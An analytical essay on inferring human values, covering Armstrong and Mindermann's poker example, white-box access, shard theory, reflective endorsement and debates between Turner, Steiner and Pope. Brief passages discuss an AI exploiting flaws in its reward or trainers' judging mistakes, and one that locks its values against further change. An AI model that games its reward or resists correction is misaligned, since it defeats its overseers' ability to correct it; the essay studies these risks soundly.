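Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game in an appendix to discuss what inside knowledge could add. Alice has two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and have concluded from his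 confidence that he will win. Both motives are quite ordinary, but in this situation their reward functions differ only in sign.

The paper gives a short program for each Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Anyone who can read the program can tell which Alice is playing, although both make the same move. Watching her play other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, might also reveal this, but the paper notes that people who judge each other this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

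Reading the program works only if the names in it mean what they appear to mean. With its names deleted, the second program still produces a low number when Bob plays confidently, and calls when the number is low. If the number is Alice's chance of winning, she expects to lose and is calling to please Bob. If it is Bob's chance of winning, she thinks he is bluffing and is calling for the money.

An observer could compare the number with the results of many hands. If the number tends to be low when Bob wins, it looks like an estimate of Alice's chances. But it could also be an estimate of Bob's chances by someone who is bad at spotting bluffs. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that Alice is a fairly competent judge, which is an assumption about her rationality.

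### Labels for the parts

The same problem arises for brains. When Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, explained what his result meant in practice, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong replied with a second post under the same main title, *Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access*. It distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent:

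- Black-box access reveals what the agent does in every situation, which is its policy.
- White-box access also reveals its algorithm, including the parts and how they connect.
- Structured white-box access adds labels that explain what the parts do, such as "beliefs" or "preferences".

Many algorithms produce the same behaviour. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to which one an agent uses, but not to which parts of it should be labelled beliefs and which preferences. In his example, a beliefs module and a preferences module both feed into an action selector. Swapping the labels on the two modules leaves the shape of the diagram unchanged. One can also redraw the boundaries so that beliefs and preferences merely pass information along and the action selector contains everything else. This is almost the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the sensible division because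 nobody has to specify where the modules begin and end. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* concludes that, in general, an agent's full algorithm is not enough to deduce either its reward function or how rational it is.

Armstrong supports this with examples rather than a new theorem, and one commenter challenged the claim about simplicity, arguing that short programs tend to consist of reusable parts. In ice hockey, for instance, the teams switch ends for the second period, which is much easier to describe if one has separated what each team wants from how it plays. Armstrong accepted that this might be true of preferences in general and thought it worth investigating empirically.

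The commenter seems right that the boundaries between parts need not be arbitrary, as the cheese-tracking channels in the maze-solving network show. But after finding a part, we must still decide how to label it. For example, the piece of a hockey program that changes between periods could contain what the team wants or what the team believes about where goals count.

Armstrong would settle such questions with what he calls structural assumptions. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, which would help detect the swapped labels. Others are more specific, for example that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Somebody has to supply these assumptions, because observation reveals only the unlabelled algorithm.

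Another commenter asked what would follow if no part of a robot corresponded to its preferences, and they instead depended on many parts at once, through a function that exists only in observers' minds. Armstrong agreed that preferences are an interpretation of the robot, but added that they might still turn out to be a natural category once someone had put effort into defining them. On the shard account, the commenter's case is the normal one, because the same learned circuits both bring plans to mind and favour some of them. A complete wiring diagram of the shopper's brain would contain the shards, but someone would still have to specify how to infer what the shopper wants from them.

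### What learning history adds

Shard theory suggests that one can find out what a shard is for by looking at what reinforced it. The sweets shard grew because eating sweets triggered reward, so it is a shard for sweets. Learning history can be informative. Turner predicted from the maze-solving network's training alone that in other mazes it would tend to go to the top-right region, where the cheese had always been during training, and would look for cheese more strongly once there.

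However, a circuit's history does not fully determine what it is for. The cheese and the corner went together throughout training, so the training record alone is not enough to tell which of them a particular circuit pursues. The researchers had to move the cheese and edit the network to find out. The baby's juice shard is ambiguous in the same way, because juice, sugar and pouches nearly always came together in her experience.

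Learning history and white-box access do establish which way a shard pushes behaviour. If strengthening a shard makes the shopper buy more sweets, then that shard pushes towards sweets, whatever we call it. This is a physical fact, like the direction in which heat flows. But it is compatible with the sign-flipped reading, in which the shopper's brain learned to pursue sweets although the shopper wants to avoid them.

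To rule this out, one has to assume that what reinforcement has taught a person to pursue counts, at least partly, as something they want. The word "reward" makes this assumption easy to miss. In the brain, a reward is an event after which the preceding computations become stronger, and that description doesn't imply that the result is good for the person or that they want it.

This normative assumption is plausible, more so than the assumption that people are rational, but it has exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss software that shows people manipulative adverts, records that they buy the products and infers that they like those products. In their model, every situation has two versions. In one, the person behaves normally, and in the other, the software has made the person act to maximise a reward function that it selected. An observer can describe the person either as rational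 throughout, with different wants in the two versions, or as having the same wants throughout, which the software has overridden in the second version. Both descriptions fit everything the person does.

The person's history would show that the software had interfered, even if their behaviour did not. But if everything that reinforcement builds counts as a want, so does whatever the adverts have built. To exclude it, the account must also specify which kinds of learning produce genuine wants.

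The number of such additions needed is an open question. In what Armstrong calls the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as classifying a case of anchoring as a bias, and the algorithm can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. Without the examples, those texts are only more behaviour to explain, like the speeches of a dishonest politician. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that the examples do not generalise. For instance, moral ideas about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste preference.

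Shard theory makes the pessimistic scenario more likely, at least if the goal is to separate values cleanly from biases, because it predicts that a single circuit will be both a liking and a habit of planning. It also suggests looking at how each circuit formed, a kind of evidence that neither scenario includes. Developers can record this when they train an artificial network, but nobody has such a record for a human being.

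## What must still be decided if values are shards

A helper that had such a record for the shopper, along with a complete map of the shopper's brain, would know every shard, what reinforced it, and how strongly it affects the shopper's choices in each context. The helper would not need to divide the shopper's policy into a planner and a reward function. It would still have to decide what to do about the sweets, and each way of deciding requires its own normative assumption.

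### Where shards end, and which ones to serve

One reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons move between shards during training. Nobody can answer, because shards have no formal definition. When Filan asked on AXRP whether the same shard can both suggest plans and choose between them, Pope declined to say. He said the machinery could be described as two specialised shards or as two versions of one shard, and he knew of no evidence favouring either description. According to an early sketch of the theory, one can divide a network into parts in any way and call each part an agent without changing the training process.

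This vagueness does little harm to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, but it matters more to a helper who has to weigh shards against each other. In the aisle, the sweets shard outbids the health shard by 0.9 to 0.6. Suppose chocolate and toffee activate partly separate circuits, so another observer of the same brain lists two sweets shards with bids of 0.45 each. A helper who adds up the bids still gets 0.9 for sweets. A helper who serves the strongest single shard switches from sweets to health, and one who gives each shard an equal vote goes from a tie to two votes to one for sweets.

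The helper must also decide which influences deserve its help. Shard theory counts any contextual influence built by reinforcement as a value, so love for a child, a smoker's craving and a reluctance to get off the sofa are all values. Armstrong's examples of fear show how hard it is to sort such influences. People want to keep their fear of touching fire, but many who are afraid of flying would happily lose that fear. On a rollercoaster, people want some fear, but not enough to paralyse them. All three fears can affect decisions in much the same way, so the helper can't tell from that effect alone which ones to respect.

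### Averaging over the shopper's life

Suppose the helper decides that the shopper has two shards, one for sweets and one for health, and considers both worth serving. A natural way to weigh them is to average each one's activity across the contexts of the shopper's life and serve the one with the higher average. The health shard averages 0.6 whatever the mix of contexts. The sweets shard has an activity of 0.2 at the entrance and 0.9 in the aisle, so if 80% of contexts are like the entrance, it averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34.

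| Share of contexts like the entrance | Average for sweets | Average for health | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.60 | Help the shopper avoid the aisle |
| 3 in 7, about 43% | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.60 | Fetch the sweets |

The same shards therefore lead to opposite advice. Before the helper can measure which row is true, someone has to decide what to count. The shopper might spend ten seconds at the junction and five minutes among the sweets, but make one decision in each place. Sweets have the higher average when counting by time, but health leads 0.60 to 0.55 when counting by decisions.

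The helper's advice also changes which contexts go into the average. If the helper keeps the shopper out of the aisle, most contexts will be like the entrance and the average will favour staying out, whereas weekly trips down the aisle will make it favour sweets. Either policy can therefore produce the average that would justify it. The helper could also use a rule other than the average. Ranking shards by peak activation would favour sweets, and ranking them by lowest activation would favour health. The choice among these rules is a normative assumption, because no further fact about the shopper's shards would settle it.

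Pope has run into a related problem. He used to think that shards would make every trade that benefited them all and so come to act like a single utility function. He said on AXRP that he changed his mind because an agent would have to predict all its future contexts to weigh its shards, and any error would give some shards the wrong weight. He expects this to require an impossible amount of computation. The shopper's case takes one line of arithmetic, but the helper still has to choose what to average over before it can get an answer.

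Contexts that the shopper has never met are harder still, because learned influences can behave strangely in situations unlike those where they formed. Pope's example is a small classifier, trained on 200 examples of positive and negative sentences, that can steer a language model towards cheerful text. Searching for the text it scores highest would probably turn up nonsense. Another language model, which its developers had trained too heavily to produce positive text, kept turning conversations into discussions of a wedding party. When it couldn't do so, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding.

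A helper should therefore not look for whatever activates the sweets shard most strongly, which might be a drug or a flashing light. But the helper still has to decide whether the shopper would want a sugar-free sweet that tastes the same, or a pill that gives the same pleasure without eating. A full map of the brain would show how strongly the shard responds to the pill, but not whether that response is a reasonable extension of liking sweets or a malfunction.

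### Reflective endorsement

Perhaps the helper can leave these decisions to the shopper. Some of a person's shards influence what the person thinks about their other shards, and a helper could serve only the shards the person approves of. This rule, called reflective endorsement, needs no outside judge.

Reflective endorsement settles many cases, including the fears of fire and flying. Shard theory explains why people hide biscuits from themselves, an example Filan raised with Pope on AXRP. Someone with one fixed utility for biscuits and another for fitness would have no reason to hide them. On the shard account, the shards active during planning can lead the person to hide the biscuits so that the shard for eating them never becomes active. The shopper's detour works the same way, so a helper who follows reflective endorsement should help the shopper stick to it.

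However, reflection is itself a context. Pope thinks philosophical reflection activates a more abstract and introspective population of shards than choosing food does. If the shopper reflects at home or at the entrance, where no sweets are in view, asking what the shopper endorses is much like setting the share of entrance-like contexts to 100%. The sweets shard loses because it is barely active when the question comes up and contains no evaluations of other shards, but neither reason shows that it should lose.

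Endorsement also depends on other people. Pope says that people learn which of their preferences to put forward partly from social feedback, which reflects what others would like them to want. A shopper who grew up in a family where eating sweets was shameful may approve of the health shard for that reason. On the guilt reading, the shopper wanted sweets and guilt was the bias, so reflective endorsement would favor the bias over what the shopper wanted.

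The rule also has to specify when a person's endorsement counts. Pope has tested language models with a scenario in which they are considering experimental brain surgery on someone and have simulated the patient's reaction. The simulated patient, who would never have agreed beforehand, is now delighted and urges them to operate on the real one. Early models went ahead, while GPT-4 treated the sudden change of preferences as a warning. Treating later approval as sufficient would permit any operation that makes people approve of it, but counting only prior approval would imply that making a reluctant teenager finish school didn't help them, even if they were later glad of it.

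There is still a good case for preferring reflective endorsement to a plain average. Every alternative also favours some contexts over others, and a person who is reflecting can take both shards into account and consider more of the consequences than a person staring at chocolate. But anyone who finds this argument convincing already cares about considering more of the consequences, which is itself a value. Armstrong notes that philosophers in particular might want to give extra weight to preferences about preferences.

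### Armstrong's partial preferences

In 2019, three years before shard theory, Armstrong proposed explicit rules for making these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the proposal, introduces it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the inferring of preferences, but people have to build in the right assumptions.

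Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists within a person's mental model and compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich versus being poor, or walking down an alley and risking a mugging versus not doing so. Its weight is how strongly the person feels about it. Armstrong says this avoids the 2018 result because mental models are part of the brain's inner workings, not behaviour. He adds that treating them as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

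The AI system would then combine the partial preferences roughly as follows:

1. It finds out how the person would respond to short hypothetical questions. Longer ones could create preferences that were not there before.
2. It groups similar preferences and extends each group to all situations, with less weight for extreme ones.
3. It puts the results on a common scale and adds them up.
4. It raises or lowers the weights according to the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

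The result is a single utility function for one person at about one moment. Suppose the shopper's weights before the last step are 0.76 for sweets and 0.60 for health, as in the bottom row of the table. If the shopper also wishes to be less easily tempted, and this raises the weight of health by 30%, health outweighs sweets, at 0.78 to 0.76. If it raises the weight by only 20%, sweets still outweigh health. Armstrong wants the effect to depend on how strongly the person holds each preference, so that a vague wish to live up to some formal standard would not override love for a particular person. His scheme therefore takes reflection into account without always letting it prevail, but someone has to decide how much it changes the weights.

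Like shards, partial preferences belong to particular contexts and can conflict, and each person has many of them. But a partial preference compares situations, whereas a shard can push someone towards a plan without comparing it with anything. Armstrong also doesn't need a theory of how preferences form. The biggest difference is that he wants to end up with a utility function, which Turner considers the wrong type of thing to represent a value. Armstrong agrees that human preferences are very far from being a utility function. He still wants one because he expects it to remain more stable when an AI system modifies itself, and because it is easier to transfer between agents.

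One commenter pointed out that once someone has specified the procedure, the AI system has no "actual preferences" left to check its answer against. Armstrong said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning it. He hoped that many versions of the procedure would avoid disaster even if they disagreed on details, and he gave the approach a little over a 10% chance of success. Every step of his procedure is open to dispute, but its rules are written down, whereas shard theory leaves the same choices to whoever uses it.

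The rules are weakest for unfamiliar contexts. If someone prefers "natural" products and technology makes the word meaningless, Armstrong would instead use the qualities people associate with it, such as being healthy or non-polluting. Another commenter, who valued positive conscious experiences, doubted that machine learning could extend this value to every possible physical system, since that would require knowing which systems have minds. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

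Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning and sympathised with the project, thought it relied too much on hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers gave up such parts and used bigger models and more computing power. He compared the proposal to designing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He also distrusted the last step, because people often express opinions about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous for an AI system to act on. Reflective endorsement has the same problem because it relies on the same opinions.

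A commenter replied that the core of the problem is generalising well from examples, so better machine learning might solve most of it. Steiner answered that examples do not determine how to generalise from them, and that this information has to come from the model and the way people train it. His answer is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point about behaviour, and it applies equally to a complete list of the shopper's shards.

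### Growing values instead of inferring them

Shard theorists would rather not infer human values at all. *Shard Theory*, an overview of their research, describes the programme's aim as explaining how the reinforcement a learner receives relates to the values it acquires. With that knowledge, developers could train an AI system to acquire good values without writing down what anyone wants.

On AXRP, Pope compared repeating the process that forms human values to copying a painting by hand. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a hand-painted copy also has brushstrokes and smells of paint, even if nobody thought to ask for that. Similarly, repeating the process might reproduce important features that nobody knew to specify. Pope doesn't think the AI system needs any particular person's values, as long as it wants to be good and to stay that way.

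Pope finds it encouraging that blind people have much the same morals as sighted people, even though they learn from very different sensory data and evolution is unlikely to have prepared the brain for blindness. This suggests that human values do not depend on the details of what someone sees. However, blind and sighted children have similar inborn reward circuits and grow up among people who talk to them and correct them. An AI system need not have anything like those circuits. He also accepts that shard theory does not guarantee good values, because it has to account for evil people too.

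*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) described how training might make an AI system value diamonds, a simple stand-in for something people care about. Turner expected this approach to work with good design choices. He was not trying to produce an agent that maximises the number of diamonds, a goal he considers "extremely hard and anti-natural".

Steiner responded to such plans in *Shard theory alignment requires magic*, where he uses "magic" as a reminder that people don't know how to do a step. In the plan he describes, an AI system first learns to predict its sensory data. Its trainers then reward it for good behaviour on a series of tasks, until it has shards for something like human values. Eventually it becomes able to reflect on itself and protects those values from further change.

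One open question is which tasks to train the system on. If they are too simple, the system can do well without learning anything about people, and if they become hard too quickly, it may learn the wrong lesson. For instance, a beginner who plays only against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gets a reward for each captured piece will learn to trade pieces rather than to win. Another question is when the system should start to protect its values. If it starts too early, it will keep simple goals that nobody intended, and if it starts too late, it will already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The trainers must also decide whom the system should be good to, over what timescale, and what to reward when it faces an ethical dilemma.

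Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself, and that they might not need much more work, because value formation might be robust enough for the obvious set-ups to succeed. Steiner asked how anyone would find that out. Turner answered that value formation could be that robust without anyone knowing it, but agreed that being confident would take more information. Steiner said that a method is robust only to some range of choices. Trainers who think about the problem in the wrong terms will make some choices outside that range, and he expects this to reduce the chance of success exponentially. For example, if a plan depends on ten independent choices and the trainers have an 80% chance of getting each one right, they have only an 11% chance of getting them all right.

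Another supporter of shard theory thought that almost any human-friendly values would be enough to stop an AI system from killing everyone, and that trainers could correct the rest along the way. He also doubted that values get locked in, because he reflects on his own values and still changes them. Steiner was not persuaded that something that causes no problems in a human would also go well by default in an AI system.

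Turner is right that a method can work before anyone understands why, but the mere possibility that value formation is robust is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy the resulting system. Steiner suggests studying how different series of tasks lead to different learned behaviour in moderately complex environments such as Atari games, which is much the same as what Turner had already proposed.

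### What to reinforce

Even a complete science of how reinforcement forms values would not specify which values to reinforce. Pope said on AXRP that developers can train a model to be good to the extent that they can evaluate or demonstrate good behaviour. Filan objected that people make mistakes when they judge behaviour, so a model might learn to exploit those mistakes. Part of Pope's answer was that judging is often easier than doing. For example, nobody knows which 20 proteins would be the first step towards building molecular machines, but it is easy to judge that those machines should not take people apart. This is an advantage over trying to infer everything a person wants, because avoiding the worst outcomes takes only a few judgements, on which nearly everyone agrees.

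The supermarket case is less clear-cut. If trainers reward an assistant for fetching whatever the shopper asks for in the aisle, they will get a different assistant than if they reward it for keeping the shopper on the detour. They could reward it for making the shopper happy, but then they would have to decide whether to ask the shopper in the aisle or the next morning. The helper faced the same choice of context when averaging the shards, but the trainers make it for every shopper at once.

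Trainers could also leave such dilemmas out and just reward kindness and honesty. But the assistant will still meet the shopper one day and have to decide whether to fetch the sweets. A good friend would rely on assumptions about temptation and guilt that they picked up while growing up. The assistant would rely on whatever assumptions its training happened to produce, which its trainers might never have noticed. The trainers could test it in thousands of simulated supermarkets and retrain it if it did badly, but to judge how it did, they would need their own view of what the shopper wants.
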